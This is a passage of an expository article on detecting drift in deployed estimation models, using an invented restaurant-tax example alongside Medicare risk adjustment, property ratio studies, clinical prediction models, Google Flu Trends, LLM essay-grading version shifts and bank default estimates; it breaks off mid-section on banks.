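# Drift in deployed estimation models: detecting divergence from benchmarks and exploitation by those being measured

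## What a deployed estimator is and what it is checked against

A deployed estimator is a model in regular use whose numerical outputs feed payments, decisions or official figures. Public bodies, insurers and hospitals rely on such models when nobody knows the true value at the time of the decision, or when finding it for every case would cost too much. Drift is a lasting change in the relation between an estimator's outputs and the truth. A model that was right on average when it was built can drift because prices, habits and populations change while the formula stays the same. The people and firms being measured can also cause drift, since many of them gain when the model errs in their favour, and some learn how to cause such errors.

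The operator is the body that runs the estimator and acts on its outputs. The measured are the people, firms or systems whose value the estimator estimates and who gain or lose by the result. Three examples:

- Medical cost: the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) predicts what each member of a private Medicare plan will cost, and pays the insurer accordingly.
- Property value: a local assessor estimates what each house would sell for, and the owner pays tax on that figure.
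- Poverty score: a welfare agency estimates a household's living standard from details such as roof material and family size, and pays a benefit to households below a cut-off.

CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024) puts membership of the private Medicare plans at 33.9 million in March 2024, half of everyone in Medicare.

### An invented example: the restaurant tax

The following case is invented. A tax office has to tax 2,000 restaurants but cannot inspect all their books every year, so it estimates each restaurant's annual turnover. The estimate is 10,000 euros per seat, with smaller corrections for other inputs such as location and opening hours. The average restaurant has 50 seats and a true turnover of 500,000 euros, so the average estimate is right at first. The tax is 10% of the estimate, or 50,000 euros a year for the average restaurant and 100 million euros a year for all 2,000.

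Each quarter the office carries out a random audit. Inspectors draw 100 restaurants by lot, whatever the model estimated for them, and establish the true turnover from books, till records and suppliers' invoices. For each restaurant they compute the gap:

gap = (audited turnover − estimate) / audited turnover

A restaurant with an audited turnover of 500,000 euros and an estimated turnover of 450,000 has a gap of 10% and pays 5,000 euros too little. A positive gap therefore favours the restaurant. In Medicare, by contrast, an insurer gains when the estimate of its members' cost is too high.

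### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between estimates and true values on average. Write M for the estimate and T for the true value. An estimator is calibrated if, for every value v,

E[T | M = v] = v

A model is calibrated if, among all cases that received the estimate v, the true values average v. Of the restaurants whose turnover the model estimates at 400,000 euros, some may have 300,000 and others 500,000, as long as the group averages 400,000. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026) states the same condition for insurance premiums, where customers who pay the same price must together cover their own losses, without subsidy from customers who pay another price. Global unbiasedness is a weaker condition that requires only that the estimates and the true values have the same total. A tax office could satisfy it by overcharging small restaurants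 and undercharging large ones by the same sum.

The simplest check on the totals is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the sum of the true values divided by the sum of the estimates. The ideal value is 1, and a value below 1 means the model estimates too high. Some fields invert this ratio, as CMS does when it divides predicted cost by actual cost, so a value above 1 means overestimation. CMS considers values from 0.90 to 1.10 reasonably accurate. For the restaurant tax, a model at the edge of that range could leave 10 million euros a year uncollected, so an operator cannot assume that another field's tolerance will suit its own model.

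A model can have a good overall ratio of observed to expected outcomes and still be inaccurate over part of its range. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients whose data had not been used to build it. The observed-to-expected ratio was 1.01, but the estimates were good only for patients with a risk of up to about 15%, and above 20% the model overestimated the risk. The operator needs a calibration plot to find such faults, because it plots the average true value against the estimate over the whole range and shows where the curve leaves the diagonal.

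Such a comparison has to group cases by their estimate, not by their true value. When CMS sorted beneficiaries into tenths by predicted cost, the average prediction of its 2024 model was between 2.8% below and 1.4% above actual cost in every tenth. When it sorted them by actual cost, the model seemed to overestimate low-cost patients badly and underestimate the most expensive ones. CMS calls that pattern "almost inevitable", because the expensive group includes the people who had an accident or a sudden illness that no model could foresee. Similarly, if a tax inspector looks only at the restaurants with the highest audited turnover, the model's estimates will appear too low even if nothing is wrong with the model, because many of those restaurants had a good year.

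Wüthrich warns against using a plain average of rates when the rate rises with size. Suppose one restaurant has 20 seats and turns over 8,000 euros per seat, and another has 80 seats and turns over 12,000. The plain average is 10,000 euros per seat, but together they turn over 1.12 million euros on 100 seats, or 11,200 per seat. An office that charges on 10,000 per seat therefore misses almost 11% of their turnover. Weighting each restaurant by its seats corrects the total but still overcharges the small restaurant.

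Discrimination is the ability to rank cases correctly. Of two restaurants, the one with the higher estimated turnover should also have the higher actual turnover. For binary outcomes, the usual measure is the c-statistic, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

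An estimator can be calibrated without ranking cases correctly, or the reverse. If the tax office put every restaurant at the average of 500,000 euros, its estimates would be calibrated but would not rank the restaurants at all. If it halved each of a good set of estimates, the ranking would not change but revenue would fall by half. CMS's model for patients new to dialysis is close to the uniform estimate. It uses only demographic information and explains about 2% of the variation in cost between individuals, yet its average prediction is within 3% of the average cost. An earlier version predicted about 15% too much for this group. CMS corrected it by dividing the model's factors by 1.149, which lowered every estimate without changing the order of the patients.

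Calibration can fail while discrimination holds, because much of what changes over time moves nearly all cases in the same direction, and a shift shared by all cases does not change their ranking. One example is EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the model's average estimate was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.73. By 2011 the average estimate had risen to 7.6% and mortality had fallen to 2.8%, a ratio of 0.37. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 over the same period, with no systematic decline. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* reports a milder case. For a model of severe tooth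 loss fixed in 2016, the observed-to-expected ratio fell from 1.01 to 0.79 by 2024, while the area under the curve fell only from 0.864 to 0.850.

How much an estimator's error matters depends on how the operator uses the estimate. A hospital that calls in the tenth of its patients with the highest scores uses only the ranking, so it calls in the same patients even if every score shifts by the same amount. When an operator bases payments or taxes on the estimate, the full error carries through to the amount paid or owed.

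### Bias, noise and drift

The error in a single estimate consists of bias, which is shared with other cases and remains after averaging, and noise, which is specific to that case and cancels out over many cases. In the restaurant example, the individual errors have a standard deviation of 20%, so a restaurant can easily pay 10,000 euros too much or too little. This hardly affects the treasury's total revenue, because overcharges and undercharges offset each other. A shared error of 5% looks smaller on any one tax bill but costs the treasury 5 million euros a year.

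Averaging over the audits separates the two. With 100 independent errors, the standard error of the average gap, meaning the typical distance between the audited average and the true one, is

20% / √100 = 2%

The exact standard error is 1.95%, because the inspectors draw from only 2,000 restaurants. If the model is right, the average gap will be within 4% of zero in about 19 quarters out of 20. An average gap of 3% in one quarter is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong, while a gap of 8% is about four standard errors from zero and very hard to attribute to chance in the sampling.

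Property assessors have long reported bias and noise separately. They measure bias as the median ratio of estimate to sale price. Montana Department of Revenue's *DOR Quality of Reappraisal 2025* (2025) gives medians of 98.8% for homes and 93.4% for commercial property, or 1.2% and 6.6% below sale price. Assessors measure noise with the coefficient of dispersion, which State of Indiana's *2026 Level I Ratio Study* defines as the average distance of the ratios from their median, as a percentage of that median. A value of zero would mean that every property had the same ratio, which the Kansas Department of Revenue considers unrealistic. It observes that the figure seldom drops below 5 in most counties. Some noise is therefore normal in an estimator and doesn't by itself show that the model has deteriorated.

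A bias counts as drift only if it lasts. A wet summer may cut the turnover of all restaurants for one quarter, so that the model's estimates really are too high for three months and then right again. (Writers on machine learning also use "data drift" for a change in the inputs alone, which can happen without any loss of calibration.) Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, show how hard it can be to tell a temporary bias from a lasting one. They fixed a risk score on the 2015 wave of a US school survey and applied it unchanged to the next four waves. The observed-to-expected ratio was 0.825 in 2017, 0.921 in 2019, 1.021 in 2021 and 0.902 in 2023, while the ranking barely changed. An operator who had scaled all the estimates down to fit 2017 would have found about 24% more attempts than expected in 2021. Part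 of the change in the ratio may come from the survey itself, which took place in autumn instead of spring in 2021 and switched from paper to tablets in 2023.

The error in the US Veterans Health Administration's risk model, which estimates a patient's chance of death or a hospital stay within 90 days, looks more like a change of level. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 5 million veterans a year. For 2016 scores, the average estimate was 3.7% and the actual rate was 3.8%, and the two stayed close for the next two years. The average estimate was then 3.9% against an actual rate of 3.1% for 2019 scores, and 3.7% against 3.0% for 2020 scores. Two annual misses of similar size in the same direction suggest drift, but both fall in or near the COVID-19 pandemic, and the data end too early to show whether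 the old level returned.

### Benchmarks

The benchmark is the figure an operator compares an estimate with. It may be an audited value, which is the truth for the individual case or the nearest available thing to it, such as the figure in a restaurant's inspected books. Another example is the sale price or independent valuation that IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2025), a draft from the international association of property assessors, compares with each estimate. The benchmark may also be a peer group's figure, such as the turnover per seat of similar restaurants in a neighbouring city, or a prior year's figure for the same restaurant or the same group.

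Only an audited value is a direct check on an estimate's accuracy, and it is often the hardest benchmark to get. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that true values are often unavailable while a model is in use, in which case operators watch for shifts in the inputs or outputs instead.

### Two questions about a gap

According to *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), people who monitor a model want to know whether the world has changed and, if so, when. That is enough for weather forecasting, where nothing being measured gains from an error, but restaurants gain when the tax office's estimate is low. Suppose the average gap found by audits settles at 5%. Menu prices may have risen by about 5.3% while the model still uses 10,000 euros per seat, or half of the restaurants may have put a tenth of their seats into storage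 before the count without losing custom. Either would produce the same average gap. Raising the rate to 10,530 euros per seat would correct for higher prices, but if the cause is hidden seats, it would overcharge every restaurant that hid none. The tax office therefore has to find out both whether the model's estimates have moved away from the truth and whether somebody caused this deliberately.

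## How an estimator loses calibration

Much drift involves no deceit. Statisticians classify its causes by which part of the data changes. Here x is everything the operator records about a case, such as seats, location and opening hours, and y is the case's true value. P(x) is the mix of cases. P(y) is the distribution of true values, or the base rate when y is a yes-or-no outcome such as death. P(y|x) is the distribution of true values among cases with the same recorded details.

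### Level and slope

Different changes damage different parts of a model, and analysts separate the parts by regressing true values on estimates. For the restaurants, with M again standing for the estimate, the regression is

log y = a + b log M

A calibrated model has an intercept of a = 0 and a slope of b = 1. With logarithms, an error of the same percentage on every restaurant changes only a. For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts use the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of the logarithm.

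The number a, computed with b held at 1, measures whether the estimates are too low or too high overall. *Perioperative risk scores* calls it by its usual medical name, calibration-in-the-large, and notes that it is above zero when the outcome is more common than the model estimates. The number b is the slope, and a slope below 1 means the estimates are too extreme. For example, a model might estimate a risk near 100% for one group of patients and near 0% for another when the actual rates are 75% and 25%.

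If menu prices rise by 5.3%, as in the earlier example, a is about 0.05 and b is still 1, so a single multiplier corrects the model. But if the slope b falls to 0.8 while the estimate for the average restaurant stays right, a restaurant estimated at 200,000 euros actually turns over about 240,000, and one estimated at 1.25 million turns over about 1.04 million. The small restaurant then pays 4,000 euros too little and the large one about 21,000 too much, so no single multiplier can correct both bills.

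### A changed mix of cases

In machine learning, covariate shift means that the mix of cases, P(x), changes while P(y|x) stays the same. A model that is right on average for every x stays calibrated regardless of how many cases of each type there are, but few models meet that condition.

Suppose the tax office's register shows whether a business is a café or a full restaurant, but the formula doesn't use this information. Cafés turn over 8,000 euros per seat and full restaurants 12,000. An estimate of 10,000 per seat is wrong for both types, but the errors cancel in the total as long as each type has half of the seats. If the cafés' share of the seats rises to 60%, the true average drops to 9,600 and the office collects about 4 million euros a year too much.

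The error in this example is in the level of the estimates. A new mix of cases can also change the slope, b, if the new cases fall in a range where the formula fits badly. For example, if turnover per seat falls above 100 seats and several very large restaurants open, the highest estimates become too high and b drops below 1.

How to classify a change also depends on what the operator records. If the register did not distinguish cafés from restaurants, the same influx of cafés would look like a change in P(y|x), because businesses with identical entries would now have lower average turnover.

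### A changed base rate

A pure change of base rate, or label shift, means that P(y) moves while P(x|y) stays the same. Fewer patients fall ill, for example, but those who do look just as ill patients always looked. Bayes' rule shows what happens to the risk of a patient with record x:

P(y=1|x) / P(y=0|x) = [P(x|y=1) / P(x|y=0)] × [P(y=1) / P(y=0)]

The first factor on the right stays the same, so every patient's odds change in the same proportion. If the rate of a complication falls from 7.7% to 6.2%, the overall odds fall from 0.083 to 0.066, and each patient's odds are multiplied by 0.79. A patient whom the model puts at 20% now has a risk of about 16.5%. Every patient's log-odds fall by 0.23. The estimates are therefore too high, but the slope is still 1 and the ranking is unchanged. An operator who knows the new base rate can correct the estimates without refitting the model.

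In practice, the base rate seldom changes alone. In the US survey data behind *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, severe tooth loss fell from 20.2% of respondents in 2016 to 16.3% in 2024. If only the base rate had changed, fewer people would have given the answers typical of tooth loss, and the model's average estimate would have fallen a little too. The observed-to-expected ratios of 1.01 and 0.79 imply that the average estimate was between 20% and 21% in both years, so something else had changed. When the researchers trained a separate model on each year, they found that smoking and income related differently to tooth loss in the two years, although they did not correct for testing several inputs.

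### A changed relation between inputs and outcome

In machine learning, concept drift means that P(y|x) changes, so the same record goes with a different outcome than before. This can throw off either the level or the slope of the model. Higher menu prices affect only the level, but home delivery could affect the slope. If people who used to eat in large restaurants order from small ones instead, a restaurant with 20 seats can sell far more than its tables would allow, while one with 125 seats loses customers. The formula then gives too much weight to seats, and b falls below 1. The ranking also gets worse if delivery helps some restaurants of a given size much more than others.

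### A changed measuring pipeline

The measuring pipeline is everything between a case and the numbers that enter the model, such as forms, sensors, software and the staff who type in the data. When the pipeline changes, the recorded x changes even though the case itself does not. This changes P(x), and it also changes P(y|x) because the same recorded value now describes different cases.

If a new form asks only for indoor seats, a restaurant with 45 seats inside and five on a terrace goes from 50 recorded seats to 45. Its estimate falls by 10%, to 450,000 euros, although it earns as much as before. If every restaurant loses a tenth of its recorded seats, all the estimates fall by the same proportion, which is an error of level. Random typing errors affect the slope instead. Some of the highest estimates then belong to restaurants whose seat counts a clerk entered too high, so the estimates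 spread more widely than the true turnovers and the slope falls below 1.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used searches to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for influenza-like illness. The benchmark was the figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. That figure typically arrived about two weeks late, while search data were available almost at once.

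*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy et al., 2014) describes how Google Flu Trends went wrong. Google's engineers picked, from 50 million search terms, those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates and so few points, some terms were bound to match by accident. The engineers threw out some of these, such as terms about high-school basketball, which correlated strongly with flu only because both have a winter season. The finished model was still "part flu detector, part winter detector", and in 2009 it completely missed the H1N1 pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season.

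Google updated the model that year. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They overshot the actual level by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that they were more than double the CDC's figure. That is a gap beyond −100% on the scale used for the restaurants. One week's error predicted the next week's, and the size of the error varied with the time of year, so standard statistical methods could have removed much of the error.

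Google Flu Trends was less accurate over the test period than a projection from older CDC figures that used no search data. Its mean absolute error was 0.486, compared with 0.311 for the projection. Even CDC data that were three weeks old gave a better projection of current flu than Google Flu Trends did. Combining the two sources lowered the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), a follow-up on the next season, attributes part of the problem to the engineers' decision to leave past CDC reports and seasonal patterns out of the model.

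Lazer and colleagues consider changes to Google's search engine the more likely cause of the long overestimate. Google reported in June 2011 that it had started suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who looked up a cough might then search for flu, so flu-related searches could increase without any increase in flu. The model still relied on a fixed relation between the two. Google's search blog listed 86 changes to the search engine in June and July 2012 alone.

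The most common explanation at the time was that alarming news coverage in the winter of 2012–13 had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have played a part, but object that the overestimates lasted more than two years and that the model had handled earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu.

"The Parable of Google Flu" relies on circumstantial evidence for its own explanation, because Google never published the 45 search terms in the model. The paper used a public Google tool to find terms that followed the same series. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold closely tracked the model's errors. A redesigned search engine would produce this pattern, but newspaper readers worried about flu might well search for the same things.

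Lazer and colleagues distinguish two ways data from an online service can shift. In "blue team" dynamics, the provider alters the service for business reasons, as Google did. In "red team" dynamics, users manipulate the data for gain, as when political campaigns try to make their candidate trend on Twitter. The researchers saw no sign of manipulation in the flu estimates, and people searching for cough remedies had nothing to gain from a high estimate.

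### Calibration drift in clinical models

Hospitals eventually learn what happened to each patient, so their models provide more direct evidence of drift. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) built seven models of the risk of acute kidney injury during a hospital stay, using methods that included logistic regression, random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks. They built the models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, then tested each one on admissions from the following nine years.

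All seven models continued to rank patients about as well as before, with c-statistics of around 0.75 according to Van Calster and colleagues, but they came to overestimate the risk. The overestimate grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Over the same period, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, patients became older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

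Davis and colleagues found that the growing overestimate was strongly linked to the falling injury rate. The methods diverged when the relation between the inputs and kidney injury changed. Davis's 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also covers deaths within 30 days of admission. It found that a changing mix of patients did less harm to the random forest, the neural network and one type of penalised regression, which makes sense if these methods came closer to the true P(y|x) for every kind of patient. The base rate, the mix and the relation all changed in the same years, so we can't tell from the data exactly how much of the drift each one caused.

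Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, tested whether the level or the slope fails. They divided 25,344 admissions to 34 Polish intensive care units into five equal groups by date. They then fitted a model of death in intensive care on the earliest group and tested it on the next, and repeated this with each later group. The weights still worked, with the slope staying between 0.99 and 1.19 and the c-statistic between 0.75 and 0.80. But the level drifted, and in the last group the model's average estimate was 44.4%, while 40.5% of patients died.

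The individual inputs were less stable. Taken one at a time, 22 of the 48 patient characteristics changed their association with death. High blood pressure was associated with lower odds of death in the first group (odds ratio 0.85) but not in the last (1.12). Doctors recorded the condition in 37.5% of patients at first and 61.1% at the end, so the entry had come to describe a broader group of people, which is a likelier explanation than a change in the biology of blood pressure. The number of units supplying data also fell from 29 to 15. Only six characteristics still showed a change after separate adjustments for the unit and for the patients' other characteristics.

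The level can also drift the other way. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* (2026) reports a slope of 0.994 on more recent data but a level of 0.283, which means the model underestimated the risk, probably because the outcome had become more common.

The calibration slope has fallen in other hospitals too. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models during that time. One of them estimates the risk that a patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. Its slope fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that, while its c-statistic fell from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78. A sepsis model declined in much the same way. The c-statistic of a model based on medical images fell further, from 0.86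 to 0.79, but its slope fell only to 0.89, so monitoring calibration alone would have missed much of its decline.

Kopanitsa found that falling slopes were associated with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and had little to do with changes in patient demographics. This suggests a fault in the measuring pipeline, but missing data and poor calibration both got worse over time, so they may be correlated without one causing the other. Staff also acted on the systems' warnings and may have prevented some of the events the models predicted, which would make correct estimates look too high.

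A low calibration slope in later data can come from overfitting as well as drift. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026) describes a model built on 928 patients and tested on 152 later ones. The slope was 0.58, although the c-statistic was 0.88 and neither the inputs nor the base rate had changed significantly. Drift is still possible, because a test on 152 patients can easily miss a real change. But the model may also have been overfitted from the start, reflecting accidents of the original sample.

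### When a vendor updates the model

Unlike in the cases so far, an estimator built on a commercial language model can drift because the model itself changes. The operator sends a text and scoring instructions to the vendor and receives a number, but the vendor controls the model and can replace it. The estimates can then shift even if P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) stay the same.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this with 977 Brazilian practice essays that human markers had already scored from 0 to 1,000. Each of twelve language models scored every essay three times with the same instructions. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions from Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus, Amazon's Nova and Meta's Llama lines.

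| Change of version | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they had no common direction, even within the Sonnet family. Sunkavalli had expected agreement with the human markers to stay the same, but the agreement statistic, a weighted kappa, changed in four of the five pairs. Weighted kappa partly reflects differences in level. The correlations, which level doesn't affect, hardly changed. As in most of the hospital models, the level changed far more than the ranking.

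A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see scores fall by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, even if both groups wrote equally well. Sunkavalli removed this false decline by adjusting each version's scores using 100 human-scored essays, which left an error of at most 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. Staying with the old version isn't always possible, since Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 midway through the study. All twelve models ran on a single hosting platform, so some of the shifts may come from the platform's software rather than the models.

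Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided that uncertainty by using fixed copies of models with downloadable weights. The models scored proposals for machine-learning research. Zhang and Yang describe a version of a model as a function

score = g(w · z + b)

where z contains the model's assessments of separate criteria such as soundness and novelty, w contains their weights, b is an offset, and g converts the sum into a score. A change in b moves all scores in the same direction, and the operator can correct for it. A change in w puts the proposals in a different order, and no adjustment of the old scores can reproduce the new order. If g becomes nearly flat, almost every proposal gets the same score.

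The move from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mainly changed b, raising scores by about a third of a standard deviation. For Gemma 3 and 4, the evidence of a shift was weak. Mistral-Small 3.2, the successor to 3.1, gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the instructions restored some of the spread in scores, and the problem did not appear on a set of code reviews. Operators therefore have to test a new version on their own task and instructions.

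Some updates make little difference to how accurately a model chooses the better of two answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that successive releases of the MiniMax model differed in accuracy on this task by at most 0.022, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant. But this kind of test can't detect a shift that raises or lowers both answers' scores equally, because the model would still choose the same answer.

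Vendors also make unannounced changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer a particular model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probability of each possible first word or word fragment in the reply. They counted only large, abrupt shifts, because these probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed.

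Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and none at the 19 that OpenAI ran. All but three affected models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When they asked some of the providers about earlier changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and it doesn't show whether scores on a real task would change. At the average rate in the study, a tax office that relied on one such endpoint could expect an unannounced change about once every 14 months.

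## Peers, prior years and audited samples as benchmarks

A gap between the estimates and a benchmark may come from a change in the world, in the model or its inputs, or in the benchmark itself. How well an operator can tell these causes apart depends on which benchmark it uses.

### What each benchmark can show

Peer figures cost little, because somebody else has already collected them, but a peer group usually differs from the operator's own cases. Suppose the restaurants in a neighbouring city turn over 11,000 euros per seat, while the tax office's model assumes 10,000. That is a gap of 9%. In both cities, cafés turn over 8,000 euros per seat and full restaurants 12,000, but cafés have half of the seats in the office's own city and only a quarter in the other. The office can adjust for this by applying the neighbour's rates to its own mix:

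0.5 × 8,000 + 0.5 × 12,000 = 10,000 euros per seat

The gap disappears, so it came entirely from the mix of businesses.

An adjustment can also hide a real error. Comparing cities by turnover per seat adjusts for size, but the office knows only the number of seats that owners report. If every owner hides a tenth of the seats, the model still estimates 10,000 euros per recorded seat and matches the neighbouring city, but its estimate of total turnover is 10% too low.

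A peer comparison also cannot reveal an error that the peers share. If both cities use the same vendor's model and it estimates 5% too low in each, the error will not appear as a difference between them. The May 2026 draft of IAAO's standard for property assessors warns that two valuation models with a similar structure can produce values closer to each other than to sale prices. For a model used to check another, the draft recommends a different statistical method and, ideally, a separate team that handles the data independently.

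A comparison with a prior year avoids differences between places but mixes drift with real change. If a restaurant's audited turnover was 500,000 euros last year and has since grown by 5%, a model estimate of 500,000 this year matches the benchmark but is 25,000 euros too low. If last year's figure was also an estimate, its error carries over. If the office accepts any average estimate within 3% of the previous year's, estimates could fall by 3% every year without failing the check and be 14% lower after five years.

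A random audit avoids these problems because it compares estimates with the truth in the same place and year, but it costs the most. At 2,000 euros per inspection, the tax office's 400 audits a year would cost 800,000 euros, or 0.8% of the tax it collects.

Audited values can also be wrong. If inspectors miss cash sales that appear in no record, the audited turnover is too low and so is the measured gap. Inspectors who know the model's estimate may also choose a figure closer to it. If a restaurant's true turnover is 500,000 euros, the model estimates 450,000 and the inspector settles on 475,000, the measured gap is 5.3% instead of 10%. IAAO's draft therefore recommends that independent valuers see neither the assessor's values nor the working papers until they have finished. Some benchmarks can't be audited because they describe something that didn't happen, such as what members of private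 Medicare plans would have cost in the public programme.

### Deciding what moved

The tax office can narrow down the cause of a new gap with three checks:

1. Run the current model on last year's stored inputs. If the estimates differ from those it produced at the time, the model has changed.
2. Send this year's inspectors back to a sample of last year's books. If they arrive at different turnovers from their predecessors, the benchmark has changed.
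3. Count the seats in a sample of restaurants. If the counts differ from the records by more than they used to, the inputs have changed, whether through a new form or because owners are hiding seats.

If none of the checks finds a difference, the likeliest explanation is a change in the world, such as higher menu prices.

Several things can change in the same year, and comparing two groups helps to separate their effects. Suppose the office introduces the form from the earlier example, which leaves out terrace seats. Half of the restaurants have a tenth of their seats on a terrace, and the other half have no terrace. The table shows the average restaurant in each group.

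| | Audited turnover, year 1 | Audited turnover, year 2 | Estimate, year 1 | Estimate, year 2 | Gap, year 1 | Gap, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With terrace | 500,000 | 525,000 | 500,000 | 450,000 | 0% | 14.3% |
| Without terrace | 500,000 | 525,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0% | 4.8% |

Audited turnover rose by 5% in both groups, but the estimate fell only for restaurants with a terrace. The gap therefore grew by 9.5 percentage points more in that group, and the new form is the likely cause. Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. It assumes that the gaps in both groups would have grown equally without the new form. That assumption could be wrong if a warm summer filled the terraces and raised turnover faster in that group.

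The table doesn't show what caused the 4.8% gap in both groups. Prices may have risen, or the inspectors may have become better at finding cash sales, and either would produce the same figures. The only way to tell which happened is to re-examine last year's books.

The comparison also needs more audits than a single average does, because it combines the sampling errors of four averages. With individual errors of 20% and n audits per group each year, the standard error is

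20% × √(4/n)

One quarter's audits, with about 50 restaurants per group, give a standard error of 5.7 points, so a 9.5-point difference could be due to chance. A full year's audits, with about 200 per group, reduce the standard error to 2.8 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

### Ratio studies in property assessment

Property assessors have a settled routine for comparing estimates with a benchmark, which they call a ratio study. For every house that sold, they calculate

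R = assessed value / sale price

On the scale used for the restaurants, the gap is 1 − R. Here are five invented houses:

| House | Assessed value | Sale price | Ratio R | Distance from median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110,000 | 100,000 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 210,000 | 200,000 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 300,000 | 300,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 380,000 | 400,000 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| E | 850,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
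| Total | 1,850,000 | 2,000,000 | | 0.35 |

The median ratio is 1.00, in the middle of the range of 0.90 to 1.10 that IAAO accepts. The assessors' measure of noise, the coefficient of dispersion (COD), comes to 7:

COD = 100 × (average distance from the median) / median = 100 × (0.35 / 5) / 1.00 = 7

IAAO's draft gives 5 to 15 as the normal range for homes, so these assessments look good on both counts. Yet the owner of the cheapest house pays tax on 10% more than it is worth, and the owner of the most expensive on 15% less. The price-related differential (PRD) picks this up by comparing the plain average of the ratios, in which every house counts equally, with a weighted average, in which every euro counts equally:

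PRD = mean ratio / (total assessed value / total sale price) = 0.99 / 0.925 = 1.07

According to Santa Fe County's *IAAO Standards*, a price-related differential (PRD) above 1.03 tends to indicate that owners of cheap properties pay too large a share of the tax, and a PRD below 0.98 tends to indicate that owners of expensive properties do.

A single expensive house can change the result. Without house E, the mean ratio is 1.025 and the weighted ratio is exactly 1, so the PRD is 1.025, which is within the accepted range. However, the ratios of the other four houses still fall steadily as the price rises.

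The PRD also has a slight upward bias, for the same reason that CMS's model seemed to underestimate costs for expensive patients when CMS sorted patients by actual cost. A buyer who overpays moves the house up the price scale and lowers its ratio. The Idaho State Tax Commission (2026) found that 9.8% of the property categories it tested in 2025 failed the COD standard and 43.2% failed the PRD standard. The difference suggests that the errors in many Idaho assessments are related to price, but the PRD's bias may account for some of the failures.

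The main test in IAAO's draft is a new measure, the Vertical Equity Indicator, which compares the median ratio of the cheapest group of properties with that of the most expensive. The two should be within 10% of each other. The choice of this measure drew many comments. According to IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board agreed in July that the indicator would be the preferred method but assessors could use others, and a third draft was still to come.

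Assessors also have to allow for chance. In the draft's worked example, 54 sales have a median ratio of 0.868, which is below the accepted range. But the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.787 to 0.984, so an analyst cannot conclude that the jurisdiction as a whole has failed.

### Banks that rate the same borrower

Bank loans allow a closer peer comparison, because several banks often lend to the same borrower. Under the international Basel II rules, large banks can use their own models to estimate a borrower's probability of default (PD), the chance that it will fail to repay. A lower PD reduces the capital the bank has to hold against the loan, so a bank gains when its estimate is too low.

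Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied 14,870 large US loans that groups of banks had made jointly. Fifteen banks reported PDs to their supervisors between 2010 and 2013. For each loan and quarter, the researchers used the median as the benchmark:

deviation = the bank's PD − the median PD that banks reported for the same loan

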